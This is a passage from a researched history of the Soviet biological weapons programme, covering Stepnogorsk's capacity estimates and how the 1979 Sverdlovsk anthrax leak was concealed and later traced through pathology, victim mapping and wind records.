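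Western experts estimated that Stepnogorsk could produce 300 tonnes of anthrax agent in ten months. This is the best-known figure about Biopreparat, and writers often mistake it for the amount the plant actually made. It is an estimate of the plant's capacity once the government had mobilised it for war and all its production lines were running. Bozheyeva and colleagues state that full-scale production never took place at Stepnogorsk. The plant tested production methods and certified them for wartime use, which required some agent but nothing close to 300 tonnes. Multiplying the capacity by the number of years the plant existed would therefore greatly overstate how much agent it made.

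Some accounts credit at least nine Soviet sites with a capacity of hundreds of tonnes each, but these figures also describe what the sites could have produced after mobilisation. They help in judging Soviet intentions, because building a plant far larger than any civilian need is evidence of a military purpose. They are a poor guide to how much agent the Soviet Union had on a given day. Empty tanks and the lack of a stockpile at Stepnogorsk would not have shown that the plant was harmless, because it was supposed to be mostly idle in peacetime.

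In 1989 the authorities decided to convert some of the production lines to civilian drugs such as insulin and to mothball the rest, but the Soviet Union collapsed before they could do so. Kazakhstan then tried to turn the plant into the pharmaceutical business that its civilian label had implied. The successor company, Biomedpreparat, had high energy bills, a large workforce and expensive buildings, and its products cost too much to sell. American specialists who examined the site in 1997 found the buildings did not meet international standards for making pharmaceuticals. They judged that without major investment the plant could make only goods that did not require sterile conditions, such as ethanol.

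This suggests but does not prove that civilian medicine had never been the plant's main business, because the economic collapse of the 1990s ruined many genuine factories, and others may also have fallen short of international standards. The conversion never succeeded, and in 2006 the US Department of Defense dismantled two of the former production buildings, according to NTI's *Joint Stock Company Biomedpreparat Engineering Center*.

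### How many people worked for the programme

Published estimates of the programme's size run from about 25,000 people to 65,000. Much of the difference comes from what each one counts.

| Estimate | What it counts |
|---|---|
| About 25,000 | Biopreparat in the 1980s, including staff who made ordinary products |
| 25,000 to 32,000 | 20 to 30 military and civilian laboratories and institutes (FAS) |
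| 30,000 to 40,000 | Biopreparat's whole network, with its design bureaus and factories |
| 10,000 to 15,000 | The Ministry of Defence's own biological facilities, in two separate estimates |
| More than 40,000 | At least 47 laboratories and test sites across Russia (FAS) |
| Up to 65,000 | The whole programme, civilian and military, at dozens of sites |

The higher totals are roughly consistent with the lower ones. The largest figure for Biopreparat and the larger figure for the defence ministry add up to 55,000. Staff at institutes under the Academy of Sciences and the ministries of health and agriculture could account for most of the rest. Some categories may overlap, however. FAS includes military laboratories in its figure of 25,000 to 32,000, then adds about 10,000 people in defence ministry laboratories without making clear how it separates the two groups.

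None of these figures is a count of people who knowingly worked on weapons. FAS says 9,000 of the more than 40,000 workers were scientists, including 1,000 to 2,000 experts on deadly microbes. The number with F clearance must have been much smaller. If the proportion at Vector had held across a workforce of 40,000, fewer than 300 people would have had it. Vector may not have been typical, so this is a rough estimate, but it suggests how few people a foreign intelligence service could have approached for a full account.

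### Where the cover was weak

The programme was too large to go entirely unnoticed. Natalya Telezhinskaya, a historian from Stepnogorsk, told Eurasianet that she had always thought there was something different about the closely guarded fertiliser factory. Residents also knew that the town had meat and butter when larger cities did not. Telezhinskaya and many others suspected that the plant made biological weapons, but they had no way to find out what happened inside, and no free press or independent court to take their suspicions to. They learned about the anthrax only after American officials became involved.

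Remote sites had a similar drawback, because although distance kept casual visitors away, a fertiliser factory does not need to be hard to reach. The plant had high-containment laboratories, which keep dangerous microbes from escaping, and underground bunkers that looked like small grassy hills from outside. Vaccine research can justify such laboratories, but a maker of fertiliser or medicine would find it much harder to explain bunkers reportedly able to survive a nuclear attack. An analyst who recognised the bunkers would have had good reason to doubt the civilian label, but could not have learned from them which weapon the plant was meant to make.

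Unlike other anti-plague institutes, the one at Volgograd did not monitor natural sources of infection or supervise field stations. The government assigned it entirely to Problem 5 in 1971, and from 1983 to 1990 it worked closely with two Biopreparat institutes on diseases that rarely occurred in the Soviet Union. An outside specialist who knew the anti-plague system might have asked why the institute was in a place with no plague to monitor. Even then, officials could have answered with the closed legend, because a country may lawfully prepare defences against diseases that an enemy could introduce.

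Almost every suspicious feature had an innocent explanation of this kind, and a foreign government would have needed to see many such features together to be confident that the explanations were false. An insider could settle the question much more quickly. The F clearance kept the number of insiders small, but the programme needed them to choose the projects, run the institutes and decide whether the results would work as weapons. The KGB could lock up the documents they used, but they would still remember the work.

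## The 1979 outbreak and the contaminated-meat explanation

Guards, cover stories and clearances kept outsiders away from Soviet laboratories. But in April 1979 a cloud of anthrax spores escaped from one of them, Compound 19, and began killing people in the southern part of Sverdlovsk, an industrial city of 1.2 million that most foreigners could not enter. Officials told the victims' families, neighbours and doctors, who knew nothing of the weapons programme, that the cause was contaminated meat. They later told foreign governments the same.

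### The course of the outbreak

The first patients fell ill on 4 April. Two of the earliest seemed to have blocked intestines, but surgeons operated and found no blockage, according to Soviet doctors whose account is recorded in *Discussions in Moscow Regarding Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak* (Meselson, 1986). Vladimir Nikiforov, an infectious-disease specialist, arrived from Moscow on 6 April and provisionally diagnosed anthrax the next day. Laboratory tests confirmed it on 10 or 11 April.

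Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues later identified 77 patients, 66 of whom died, on average three days after their first symptoms (*The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, 1994). New cases appeared until mid-May. The Russian government's list of the dead has 68 names. The researchers left out three of these people, whose preserved tissue did not support a diagnosis of anthrax, and added one unidentified man.

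An emergency commission in Chkalovskiy, the southern district where most patients lived and worked, ran the response at first. Around 10 April a regional commission took over, and the Soviet deputy minister of health, Pyotr Burgasov, directed the work. From 12 April most suspected cases went to city hospital No. 40, which set aside areas for screening, intensive care and autopsies. Medical teams disinfected patients' kitchens and sickrooms and gave their households an antibiotic. Crews put the dead in coffins with chlorinated lime and buried them all in one part of a city cemetery. In mid-April local clinics began vaccinating healthy adults aged 18 to 55, and about 80 percent of the 59,000 eligible people received at least one dose.

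### How officials built the meat account

Posters, leaflets, newspapers and local radio warned residents that meat from private sellers might carry anthrax. At checkpoints on the roads from the south, officials confiscated uninspected meat and burned it. Police shot stray dogs, about 300 of them by the Soviet doctors' count, and medical teams collected meat samples from patients' homes. These measures gave residents good reason to connect the deaths with food.

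Many of the people who carried out these measures may have believed that contaminated meat had caused the outbreak. In *How to Catch a Lab Leak*, a Statecraft interview he gave at 94, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson says he is sure the lie began with the staff of Compound 19. He argues that the general in charge was unlikely to have telephoned Moscow to report that he had killed a large number of Soviet citizens. Meselson has no document to support this. If he is right, health officials could at first have been deceived about the cause.

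Some of the measures fitted the official explanation poorly. Fire brigades washed trees and the outsides of buildings in the worst-affected neighbourhood, and work crews asphalted several unpaved streets. These steps make sense if officials feared that spores had settled outdoors, but people eating infected mutton would not have spread spores to trees. Vaccinating some 47,000 city dwellers was also a large undertaking if the danger came from a few batches of illegal meat. It was less unusual in the Soviet Union than elsewhere, however, because nearly two million people there received anthrax vaccine every year.

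The KGB confiscated the hospital and public health records of the epidemic, so local doctors could no longer compare cases or show colleagues the files. Other false accounts also circulated. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001), a collection of 32 declassified documents, summarises an American intelligence report of October 1980 based on an observer in the city. According to the report, cover stories there still referred to a gas explosion that had killed 100 people. In 1982, another informant attributed the incident to an explosion at a chemical factory.

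In 1980, after news of the outbreak had reached the Western press, Soviet medical, veterinary and legal journals published articles about it. Nikiforov and the chief epidemiologist of the Russian republic wrote the medical article. The legal journal *Chelovek i Zakon* ("Man and the Law") described a woman south of Sverdlovsk who had committed a crime by dumping an infected cow in a well. The articles gave foreign scientists details to examine, and the account looked more natural because its parts were spread across several fields.

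### Why the explanation was credible

Anthrax was endemic in the region. Soviet doctors counted 156 outbreaks among animals at 32 sites between 1949 and 1978, about five a year. People who raised a few sheep or cows had an obvious motive to sell a sick animal's meat before a vet could condemn it. Contaminated feed, which the Soviet Union later named as the original source, had also caused limited outbreaks on American farms. The Los Angeles Times article *Soviet Germ Lab Caused Epidemic in '79* (1992) grants that the explanation had at least "the ring of truth".

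In Abramovo, a village 50 kilometres from Compound 19, local vets recorded the deaths of seven sheep and a cow between 5 and 10 April and confirmed anthrax. Laboratories also found the disease in samples from three other villages. Vets reported animal deaths before doctors reported human ones, the order that the contaminated-meat explanation required. The livestock had caught anthrax from the same airborne release as the people in the city, so officials could present a real animal outbreak as the cause of the human deaths.

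### Émigré rumours and the first American reports

News of the accident reached the West through *Possev*, a Russian-language magazine that an anti-Soviet émigré group published in Frankfurt. The biochemist Zhores Medvedev traced the story's path in *New Scientist* in July 1980. Kaplan, who ran the Pugwash Conferences between Eastern and Western scientists, sent the article to the head of the Soviet disarmament delegation in Geneva as evidence against the American charges (Kaplan, 1980).

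Medvedev had good reason to distrust the early reports. In October 1979 *Possev* placed the accident in Novosibirsk, the wrong city, and reported several thousand deaths. The British magazine *Now!* repeated the story and added that two scientists ran the secret institute responsible. Medvedev recognised both names and knew the men worked in other fields and often travelled abroad. In January 1980 *Possev* published a second version, about an explosion at "military settlement Number 19" in Sverdlovsk. According to this account, a north wind carried the bacteria over the village of Kashino, the first deaths came on 4 April, and 30 to 40 people then died every day for a month. The West German tabloid *Bild* printed this version in February.

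The second story was right about the compound, the wind and one of the villages, and its starting date was the day the first patients fell ill, but it exaggerated the deaths more than tenfold. A reader in 1980 could not tell the accurate details from the invented ones, and could reasonably dismiss the whole account because of what the same magazine had printed three months earlier.

American intelligence agencies were cautious at first. On 15 October 1979 the CIA reported an émigré's claim that 40 to 60 people had died in May after an accident at a biological warfare institute. It noted that anthrax might be involved, but found too little evidence to blame the illegal storage of weapons. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) reached a similar conclusion two weeks later. Analysts then went back to satellite images and intercepted communications from the previous spring. They found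 signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, and of a visit to the city by the defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov. By January 1980 the CIA considered the émigré reports consistent with its other information.

### The inquiry of March 1980

The first conference to review the BWC opened in Geneva on 3 March 1980 and was due to end on 21 March. On 17 March the American ambassador in Moscow raised the outbreak with the Soviet foreign ministry. Newspapers were reporting the matter within a day. Time's *Infected meat or a weapon?* reported that a State Department spokesman had spoken publicly of "disturbing indications" that the Soviet Union might have violated the treaty. The article counted the affair among the Carter administration's overreactions.

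Viktor Komplektov, who headed the foreign ministry's American department, delivered the Soviet reply on 20 March. The State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union to the Department of State* (1980) contains a translation. The ministry acknowledged an "ordinary outbreak" of anthrax among animals in March and April 1979. It said people had caught the intestinal form from meat that had escaped veterinary inspection, denied that there had been any quarantine, and mentioned no deaths. The ministry argued that the outbreak was natural and therefore had nothing to do with the BWC, so the Americans had no grounds for asking about it. It also accused them of trying to cast a shadow over the treaty while its members were meeting.

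The American diplomat who received the reply answered that Washington had to raise the matter before the conference ended. The timing therefore made sense, but it also let the Soviet side treat a factual question as a political attack. TASS, the Soviet news agency, did this on 24 March in an article called "A Germ of Lying", which repeated the natural explanation and accused Washington of stirring up the arms race and waging psychological warfare. The Soviet Union had now answered, and the duty to consult under Article V could require little more.

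Medvedev recalled that for a few days Washington seemed to accept the explanation. But on 28 March the State Department told its Moscow embassy that it was not satisfied and wanted confidential talks between medical, public health and veterinary specialists. The next day, Beecher (1980) reported in *US rejects Soviet anthrax claim* that the administration had decided to reject the meat account outright.

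In April, American diplomats in Geneva heard that Moscow might ask the World Health Organization to investigate. They suspected that the Soviet government would set the terms, keep foreign specialists out of Sverdlovsk and rule out any finding of an explosion. Their suspicion was reasonable, since investigators limited to Soviet documents would have seen only what Moscow chose to release. The Soviet government continued to refuse visits to the city, and no independent foreign team began work there until June 1992.

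### What American analysts concluded

The agencies had reached a joint view before the ambassador's meeting. The Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk*, which the State Department forwarded to Moscow on 15 March, concluded that an accident at the military site had caused the disease, "probably pulmonary anthrax" (the inhalational form). All the agencies except the State Department also saw a "high probability" that the site still had an active weapons programme. The State Department agreed that the accident was evidence of biological warfare stocks, but found too little evidence of current production.

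To show that the accident was evidence of a treaty violation, the analysts had to show that the anthrax had no peaceful purpose. They argued that so many victims implied a large release, and that the site must therefore have held more of the bacterium than peaceful work could require. This was a sensible use of Article I's wording on quantity. But the argument depended on the number of victims, which the analysts knew only from rumour, and on the number of spores needed to infect each one.

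Several scientists pointed out that a leak from Compound 19 could have come from defensive research, which the treaty allows. Medvedev made a similar point about vaccine production. The Defense Intelligence Agency described peaceful and military disease research as "virtually indistinguishable", though it thought the accident pointed to work the treaty prohibits. Proof that the victims had inhaled spores from a military site would therefore have disproved the meat account without fully proving a violation.

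The Americans were right about the form of anthrax and the site it came from, but wrong about much else. In November 1980 the Washington Post (1980) reported that a loud explosion had jolted residents in late April, more than three weeks after the first illnesses. In 1986 the DIA published a pamphlet on the Soviet biological threat. Einsel (1988) attached its section on the accident to *Soviet Explanations of 1979 Anthrax Outbreak*, a memorandum for the CIA's deputy director. The table compares these and other American claims with what investigators learned later.

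| Question | American claims | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| When did the outbreak begin? | May 1979 (CIA and DIA, October 1979); after an explosion in late April (Washington Post) | First illnesses on 4 April |
| How many people died? | 40 to 60 (CIA, October 1979); 200 to 2,000 (US Air Force, 1980); hundreds within ten days (DIA, 1986) | At least 66 to 68 over about six weeks |
| What released the spores? | Probably an explosion in a pressurised system (DIA, 1986) | A filter that maintenance staff failed to replace, by later accounts from people in the programme |
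| Who ran the response? | Almost exclusively the military (CIA, about 1980) | Civilian commissions, with little or no military help |
| How did people catch the disease? | By inhaling spores, and later by eating infected meat | By inhaling spores, in the fatal cases |

Estimates of the death toll became less accurate as reports accumulated. The CIA's first figure, from a single émigré, was close to the true number, while later figures drew on rumours passed through many people. Accounts of the military's role may disagree partly because they describe different places. Meselson and colleagues learned about the response in the city and conducted no interviews inside Compound 19. The army may have cleaned its own site, where satellites had photographed the trucks, and left the rest of Sverdlovsk to civilians.

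The mixed theory of inhaled spores followed by infected meat arose from a mistake about incubation, the time between infection and illness. Inhaled anthrax spores can take weeks to cause illness. Experiments in the 1950s had shown this, but nobody working on the case remembered them, and textbooks gave an incubation period of five to seven days. A cloud of spores passes within hours, so by the textbook figure everyone who breathed it in should have fallen ill by the middle of April, yet new patients kept arriving until the middle of May. CIA and DIA analysts therefore assumed that the cloud had also infected cattle and that the later victims had eaten the beef. This accounted for the dates, but it meant accepting the Soviet explanation for some of the deaths.

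### Meselson's reasons for doubt

The same mistake led Meselson to take the meat account seriously. He had helped persuade President Nixon to give up biological weapons, so he was a natural choice when the CIA wanted a scientist to check its evidence. According to the Meselson Archive's *Sverdlovsk Correspondence*, Julian Hoptman, the agency's main working-level analyst on the outbreak, called him to CIA headquarters early in 1980. He spent several days there, staying at Hoptman's house, and believed he saw everything Hoptman saw.

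Much of that evidence was second-hand. One important source, a doctor who had been in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak and later emigrated to Israel, thought the victims had inhaled the bacteria, but he had not treated any of them. Meselson also noticed that the American theory required a second group of patients with intestinal anthrax, while the intelligence reports contained no sign of any. He took this as a reason to doubt the informants' medical knowledge. His criticism of the theory was fair, but the informants had probably described no intestinal cases because there were none among the dead.

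He thought that six weeks of new cases ruled out a single cloud of spores, whereas infected meat could sit in a refrigerator and make people ill for weeks. He also looked up the villages that a Soviet veterinary journal had named, and found that four of them lay in a straight line. In 1980 he thought the line might simply follow the main road into the city, but it later helped to prove that the wind had carried the spores.

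Donald Ellis, an American physicist, was working in Sverdlovsk on a scientific exchange that spring and noticed nothing unusual. Soviet doctors dated his first stay from mid-April to mid-May, which covers only the later part of the epidemic. His report was evidence against stories of a thousand deaths or a sealed-off city, but only weak evidence against a leak. Fewer than a hundred people fell seriously ill, most of them in one district of a city of more than a million, and a visiting physicist had no particular reason to hear about them.

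Meselson concluded in an unclassified memorandum of April 1980 that somebody had to visit Sverdlovsk. By his account, a senior Soviet science official was willing to help but withdrew in 1983 after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner. The health ministry later told him that one of its officials had gone to the city to save him the trouble and had found nothing. In August 1986 the Soviet government invited him to Moscow, but not to Sverdlovsk.

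### The detailed Soviet account of 1986 and 1988

Over several days Burgasov, Nikiforov and two other doctors gave Meselson a far more detailed explanation than the foreign ministry had offered in 1980. They said a wet summer in 1978 had left farmers short of fodder, so the authorities let private owners buy a feed supplement of ground grain and slaughterhouse waste. By their account, a plant at Aramil, southeast of the city, produced a 29-ton batch without following the rules for sterilising it. Workers carried raw and sterilised material in the same wheelbarrows, and nobody tested the product for bacteria. The batch went on sale on 25 March and sold out four days later. Animals that ate it caught anthrax, and their owners slaughtered them illegally and sold the meat at private markets in southern Sverdlovsk.

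In April 1988 Soviet health officials repeated the contaminated-meat account to audiences in Washington, Baltimore and Cambridge, Massachusetts. They reported 96 human cases, 79 intestinal and 17 of the skin, with all 64 deaths among the intestinal cases. The total was plausible and the number of deaths was nearly correct, but the officials misreported which form of the disease most victims had.

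The account was persuasive partly because it blamed Soviet factory workers, farmers and vets for serious negligence, an embarrassing admission that a listener might not expect of propaganda. The doctors showed autopsy photographs and handed over original warning leaflets and a report that Burgasov had signed on 25 May 1979. They could also explain almost every oddity in the data. For example, about 30 percent of the victims worked at one ceramics factory, and the doctors said the factory had sold its workers meat from 15 cattle carcasses, at least one of them infected.

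The reported dates allowed little time for contaminated meat to cause the outbreak. The doctors put the first animal case on 29 March and estimated that people fell ill three to five days after eating infected meat. Five patients reached hospital on 4 April, so owners would have had to slaughter the first sick animals and sell the meat, and customers to eat it, within about three days. This was possible, but Meselson had no independent records to check it against.

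The laboratory evidence was also weaker than it sounded. The doctors said that bacteria from the feed, the meat and the victims belonged to the same strain. Soviet laboratories had based this conclusion on tests of the bacterium's outer capsule and of how readily it killed mice, which could hardly distinguish between similar virulent strains. The doctors also said that the victims' lungs were free of haemorrhage, but only independent pathologists examining the tissue could have checked this.

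Major General David Einsel, a senior American intelligence officer, set out the case against the new version in April 1988. He granted that it was "plausible" to people without access to intelligence. But the Soviet Union normally had about 17 cases of intestinal anthrax a year, so 79 in one city within six weeks would have been more than four times the usual national total. He wrote that earlier Soviet accounts had admitted few or no deaths and had blamed meat from a restaurant, while the doctors now said that none of the cases came from restaurants. Two-thirds of the victims were men, nearly all were adults, and no household had more than one case. Einsel thought this pattern looked more like an accident that exposed people at work than an outbreak from meat shared by families.

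The Soviet officials replied that the head of a household got the largest portion of meat, and that heavy drinking had left many men with ulcers or gastritis that made infection easier. This might explain the number of men, but it did little to explain why only one of the first 76 patients was under 20. A cloud of spores drifting over houses and schools did not obviously explain that either. The household evidence was less decisive than Einsel suggested. The doctors estimated that hundreds or even thousands of people had eaten infected meat. If only a small fraction of them fell ill, two cases in the same family would have been uncommon.

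Soviet officials also changed what they admitted about Compound 19. In October 1987, they declared a Sverdlovsk facility to other BWC members as a site for biological defence (State Department, 1988). Meselson recalls that Nikita Smidovich, a Soviet diplomat, had asked him in Geneva for the site's coordinates because the defence ministry would not give them to the foreign ministry. Meselson had a set from the CIA and passed them on. He was recalling this decades later, but if his account is accurate, some of the diplomats defending the Soviet Union knew less about the site than the Americans did.

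### Yellow rain and the argument over proof

Meselson published what the Moscow doctors had told him, and many readers took it for his own opinion. He now says that he should have made the difference clear, and that he was unsure at the time whether the doctors were telling the truth. But records from the period show that he leaned further towards believing them. In September 1986 he told American officials that the Soviet story "seemed to hang together" but still needed checking, and that neither side had given a satisfactory explanation. In 1988 he called the meat explanation "completely plausible and consistent" with what scientists knew about anthrax. In May 1989 he testified to the Senate that the evidence supported it.

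He also distrusted the American case because of the Reagan administration's claim, made in 1981 and 1982, that the Soviet Union and its allies were using fungal toxins, known as "yellow rain", in Southeast Asia. In a February 1982 estimate, the CIA concluded that the Soviet Union had developed the toxins and helped Laotian and Vietnamese forces turn them into weapons, and that attacks had killed thousands of people since 1976. The administration presented yellow rain and Sverdlovsk together as proof that Moscow was breaking the BWC, and government lawyers examined both charges in the same memorandum.

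Later investigations, some involving Meselson, failed to substantiate the yellow rain charges. Wampler and Blanton think the episode probably strengthened his doubts about Sverdlovsk, because the same intelligence agencies backed both accusations. It was reasonable to ask for better evidence from agencies that had been so confident about a charge they could not support. But the error in Asia had no bearing on what had happened in the Urals, where the satellite images and émigré reports pointed to a particular military site. By joining the two charges, the administration had encouraged people who rejected the yellow rain charge to doubt the stronger case about Sverdlovsk.

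Meselson's critics thought he had been too trusting. State Department officials complained that he had not pressed the Soviet doctors with "tough questions". Einsel suspected that Moscow had hastily arranged the 1986 visit to influence the BWC review conference that September, and that the 1988 meetings would serve to discredit the American accusations. Others called Meselson an apologist for the Soviet Union. In *Plague Wars*, Tom Mangold and Jeff Goldberg later criticised him for lending scholarly support to a false account.

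Einsel was probably right that the visits helped Moscow, since an eminent American scientist was giving its explanation a respectful hearing. Meselson had a defensible reason to listen, because only his hosts were willing to discuss individual patients, and he kept asking to see the city itself. His 1989 Senate testimony is harder to defend. He had heard the Soviet case in detail but had still not been able to test it in Sverdlovsk, so he had grounds to call it possible but hardly to say that the evidence favoured it. The intelligence analysts were right about the cause, but they had publicly linked it to an explosion, a military takeover and hundreds of deaths within days. Outside scientists who doubted those details were often right.

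### Russian journalists and the local doctors

Meselson had questioned doctors Moscow had sent to treat the victims, but neither he nor the American analysts could go to Sverdlovsk to question the city's own doctors. Under Gorbachev's policy of openness, Russian journalists could question them and publish the answers. On 22 August 1990 Natalya Zenova wrote in the weekly *Literaturnaya Gazeta* that an accident at a secret military facility had caused the epidemic. She reported that local people believed the military was still covering it up that spring, and she called for a parliamentary inquiry. Sergey Parfenov published a second investigation, "The Secret of the 'Sarcophagus'", in the magazine *Rodina* in October.

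Journalists in this period interviewed Sverdlovsk doctors who questioned whether food had caused the disease. Their doubts carried more weight than the émigré reports of 1979 and 1980 because the doctors were named and had worked in the city during the outbreak. Journalists also spoke to officials at the military facility, who said that in 1979 they had been developing a better anthrax vaccine and knew of no escape. The officials thus admitted working with anthrax beside the affected district, which the foreign ministry had not mentioned in its 1980 reply.

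CIA analysts read Zenova's article within two weeks. They thought that Boris Yeltsin's long connection with Sverdlovsk might force the authorities to offer a new explanation, but that recent cleaning at the military site could prevent a thorough investigation. In October 1991 Peter Gumbel, the Moscow bureau chief of the *Wall Street Journal*, interviewed families, doctors and hospital workers, and found the official version full of inconsistencies and falsehoods. By June 1992 the Russian press had alleged a cover-up in about a dozen articles, and in some of them had asked what Yeltsin knew as the region's party chief.

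In November 1991 the newspaper *Izvestiya* printed a retired general's explanation of the leak. He said the KGB had told him that someone had arrived early at the laboratory and started work without turning on the safety filters. Meselson still does not know whether this is true. The doctors' testimony was stronger evidence, but they had to rely on memory because the KGB had taken the records that could have shown who the patients were and where they lived.

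## How victims' movements, the wind and tissue samples identified the source

The KGB confiscated the hospital's records, but two Sverdlovsk pathologists, Faina Abramova and her colleague Lev Grinberg, kept preserved tissue from many of the dead and their own autopsy notes. This material showed how the victims had caught anthrax. Meselson and colleagues identified where and when the victims were exposed by working out where they had been just before the first people fell ill.

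### What the pathologists kept

Grinberg first heard about the disease at a party. As they danced, Abramova whispered to him that a man she had autopsied that day had died of anthrax, according to an extract from David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* reproduced by the bookseller AbeBooks. The next day he saw the bodies of three women, all with the same bleeding in the lungs and lymph nodes. Abramova took samples from the autopsies.

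The two pathologists preserved tissue in paraffin blocks and kept notes on the organs of 42 victims. Connor (1993), in *How the Russians poisoned their own*, quotes Grinberg as saying they showed the samples to nobody because they were "our intellectual property". Grinberg had no contact with the security services about them. David Walker, an American pathologist who later worked with the pair, suspected that the authorities let foreign scientists into the city in 1992 because they thought there was nothing left to find.

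Abramova and Grinberg had reached their conclusion before the foreigners arrived. According to letters in the Meselson Archive, Meselson asked them in August 1992 whether a draft paper made this clear enough, because he wanted them to have the credit. He also returned a copy of an older manuscript of theirs, which he guessed dated from 1982. He had obtained it in Moscow from the son of Vladimir Nikiforov, the specialist who had helped present the contaminated-meat account.

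Abramova, Grinberg and colleagues published their results in March 1993 in *Pathology of inhalational anthrax in 42 cases from the Sverdlovsk outbreak*. The autopsies consistently showed bleeding and dead tissue in the lymph nodes that drain the lungs, and bleeding and inflammation in the space between the lungs. Laboratories had grown the bacterium from 20 of the bodies, and the pathologists could see it under the microscope in nearly all of them. Eleven victims also had a small patch of pneumonia where the bacteria had apparently entered the lung.

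The pathologists concluded that the bacteria had spread from the chest through the blood, causing the bleeding that 39 of the 42 victims had in several areas of the stomach or intestines. Bacteria that enter through the gut should inflame the abdominal lymph nodes that drain it, but only nine victims had such inflammation. Spread through the blood also explained the bleeding around the brain in 21 victims. Because the bleeding in the stomach or intestines seemed to support the Soviet explanation, a doctor who looked only at the intestines could have sincerely diagnosed the wrong form of anthrax.

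Damage to the chest proves inhalation only if infected food does not cause the same damage, so Meselson asked the pathologists for published evidence that it does not. They referred him to a Soviet book from the mid-1930s. In November 1992 the question was still on his list of matters to investigate. There was little evidence for comparison, but the patches of pneumonia and the mostly normal abdominal nodes also pointed to infection through the lungs. Later, in *Quantitative pathology of inhalational anthrax I*, Grinberg, Abramova and colleagues re-examined 41 of the cases and still classed them all as inhalational.

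Olga Yampolskaya, one of the paper's four authors, had treated patients in intensive care in 1979. In 1986 she was among the doctors in Moscow who gave Meselson the Soviet account, which he found persuasive at the time. The 1993 paper presented evidence against that account.

### Reconstructing the list of victims

The tissue could not show where the spores had come from. Meselson had planned a study to find out before he knew what evidence the pathologists had, and he brought standard interview forms and 1979 weather data. He told a colleague that the study's main aim from the start was to distinguish an airborne source from a food-borne one. The two investigations therefore tested the meat account independently.

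Sergei Borisov, a professor at Ural State University who was preparing the visit, warned in May 1992 that people involved in the 1979 outbreak were tired of questions and still felt bound by the prohibitions of that time. He asked Meselson to bring written permission from Moscow. The team arrived in June with letters of introduction from President Yeltsin's adviser on ecology and health, and returned in August 1993.

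With the official files gone, Meselson and colleagues had to combine several incomplete sources:

- The Russian government had a list of 68 people who had died, compiled from KGB records so that it could compensate their families. A member of parliament gave the researchers a copy.
- The sociologist Jeanne Guillemin directed household interviews about 43 of the people on the list and nine survivors.
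- In the cemetery section for anthrax victims, the researchers found 61 grave markers with names from the list. Another five had illegible or missing nameplates.
- The pathologists' notes covered 42 people, of whom all but one unidentified man were on the list.
- Hospital lists named about 110 patients whom doctors had apparently screened for anthrax. They recorded 48 deaths, 46 of them of people on the government's list.
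- Five survivors had full clinical histories.

The KGB could have left inconvenient names off its list, so the researchers checked it against gravestones and pathologists' notes. They concluded that the list probably included most or all of the people who had died of anthrax.

The researchers published a table giving, where known, the age, sex, dates of illness and probable location of each of the 77 patients they identified. Meselson withdrew the paper from *Nature* in 1994 after an editor wanted to cut the table, and sent it to *Science*. The table let readers check the argument case by case, which nobody had been able to do with the Soviet account or the American intelligence.

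### The strip south of Compound 19

The researchers knew where 66 patients, some of whom had survived, lived and worked. They mapped each patient's probable daytime location in the first week of April 1979. They placed most people at work, but put pensioners, night workers, the unemployed and people on holiday at home. They placed anyone who lived, worked or was attending classes in a military compound inside that compound.

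This put 57 of the 66 victims in a narrow strip about 4 km long, running from Compound 19 to the city's southern edge. Three of the other nine lived in the strip but worked elsewhere, so the researchers mapped them at home instead, which raised the total to 60. That step favoured their hypothesis, since they checked a second address only for people whose first address fell outside the strip. But even without those three, 57 of 66 is a remarkable concentration in a city of 1.2 million.

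Most of the remaining six had a possible reason to be in the strip. One drove a truck, one laid pipes and one worked on telephones. A fourth had a temporary job in the district, and a fifth was on holiday. The researchers knew too little about the sixth to suggest a reason.

The strip began at Compound 19 and crossed Compound 32, a neighbouring army base. It then ran through a neighbourhood of small private houses to the ceramics factory where Soviet doctors had said workers bought infected meat. Eighteen of the 77 patients worked at the factory, ten of them in one large, undivided pipe-making building. The five Compound 32 residents who died had all lived in four adjacent apartment blocks on its eastern side.

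Six villages with reports of anthrax in livestock lay beyond the city on the same line. The farthest, Abramovo, was 50 km from Compound 19. Meselson had noticed in 1980 that four villages named in a Soviet journal formed a straight line. He could now extend that line back through the human cases to the compound. Some of the animal-death records came from Pyotr Burgasov, the former deputy health minister who had defended the contaminated-meat account.

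### How the researchers dated the release

Nine of the mapped patients lived and regularly worked outside the affected part of the city. Relatives and friends told the interviewers that five of the nine had been attending classes for military reservists at Compound 32. The classes began at 8.30 on Monday 2 April, and the men went home every evening. One family still had diary notes that confirmed the dates.

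If the reservists caught anthrax at or near the base, they must have been infected during the day, no earlier than that Monday morning. The first known patients fell ill on 4 April, so the spores had probably escaped by then. This left a period of about two days in which the release could have happened.

The researchers then looked for a wind that could have carried spores along the strip. Observers at the city's Koltsovo airport had recorded the wind every three hours, and a research centre in Colorado held copies of their reports. Between the start of the classes and the first illness, the wind blew along the strip only on 2 April, from 4 a.m. to 7 p.m. For the rest of the month, fewer than 2 percent of reports recorded a wind from that direction. The researchers concluded that the spores escaped from Compound 19 during the day on Monday 2 April.

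The conclusion would hold even if some of the evidence were wrong. The airport is 10 km east of the ceramics factory, so the wind over the factory may have differed slightly, but it is unlikely to have blown in a completely different direction for 15 hours. If the recorded dates of the earliest illnesses were a few days too early, the release could have come later in the week, but winds along the strip were rare then too.

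The Monday daytime date conflicts with a Russian source, cited in Leitenberg and Zilinskas's 2012 history, who placed the release in the evening or night of 2 to 3 April. By then the reservists had gone home, and after 7 p.m. the airport no longer reported a wind along the strip. The daytime date is more convincing because it rests on the movements of particular people and a weather record made at the time, whereas the Russian source may have been repeating hearsay.

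### What infected meat would have predicted

The meat account fits some of the evidence, because anthrax had killed animals south of the city. The table compares what that account predicts with what the two research teams found.

| Evidence | What infected meat would predict | What researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Location of patients | Cases wherever buyers lived or ate the meat | 60 of 66 mapped patients in one narrow strip |
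| Direction of the wind | No connection with the cases | Human and animal cases in line with the wind of 2 April |
| Order of illness | Animals fall ill before people | First known human illness on 4 April, first confirmed animal deaths on 5 April |
| Owners of sick animals | Some of the earliest human cases | No human anthrax in Abramovo, according to its residents |
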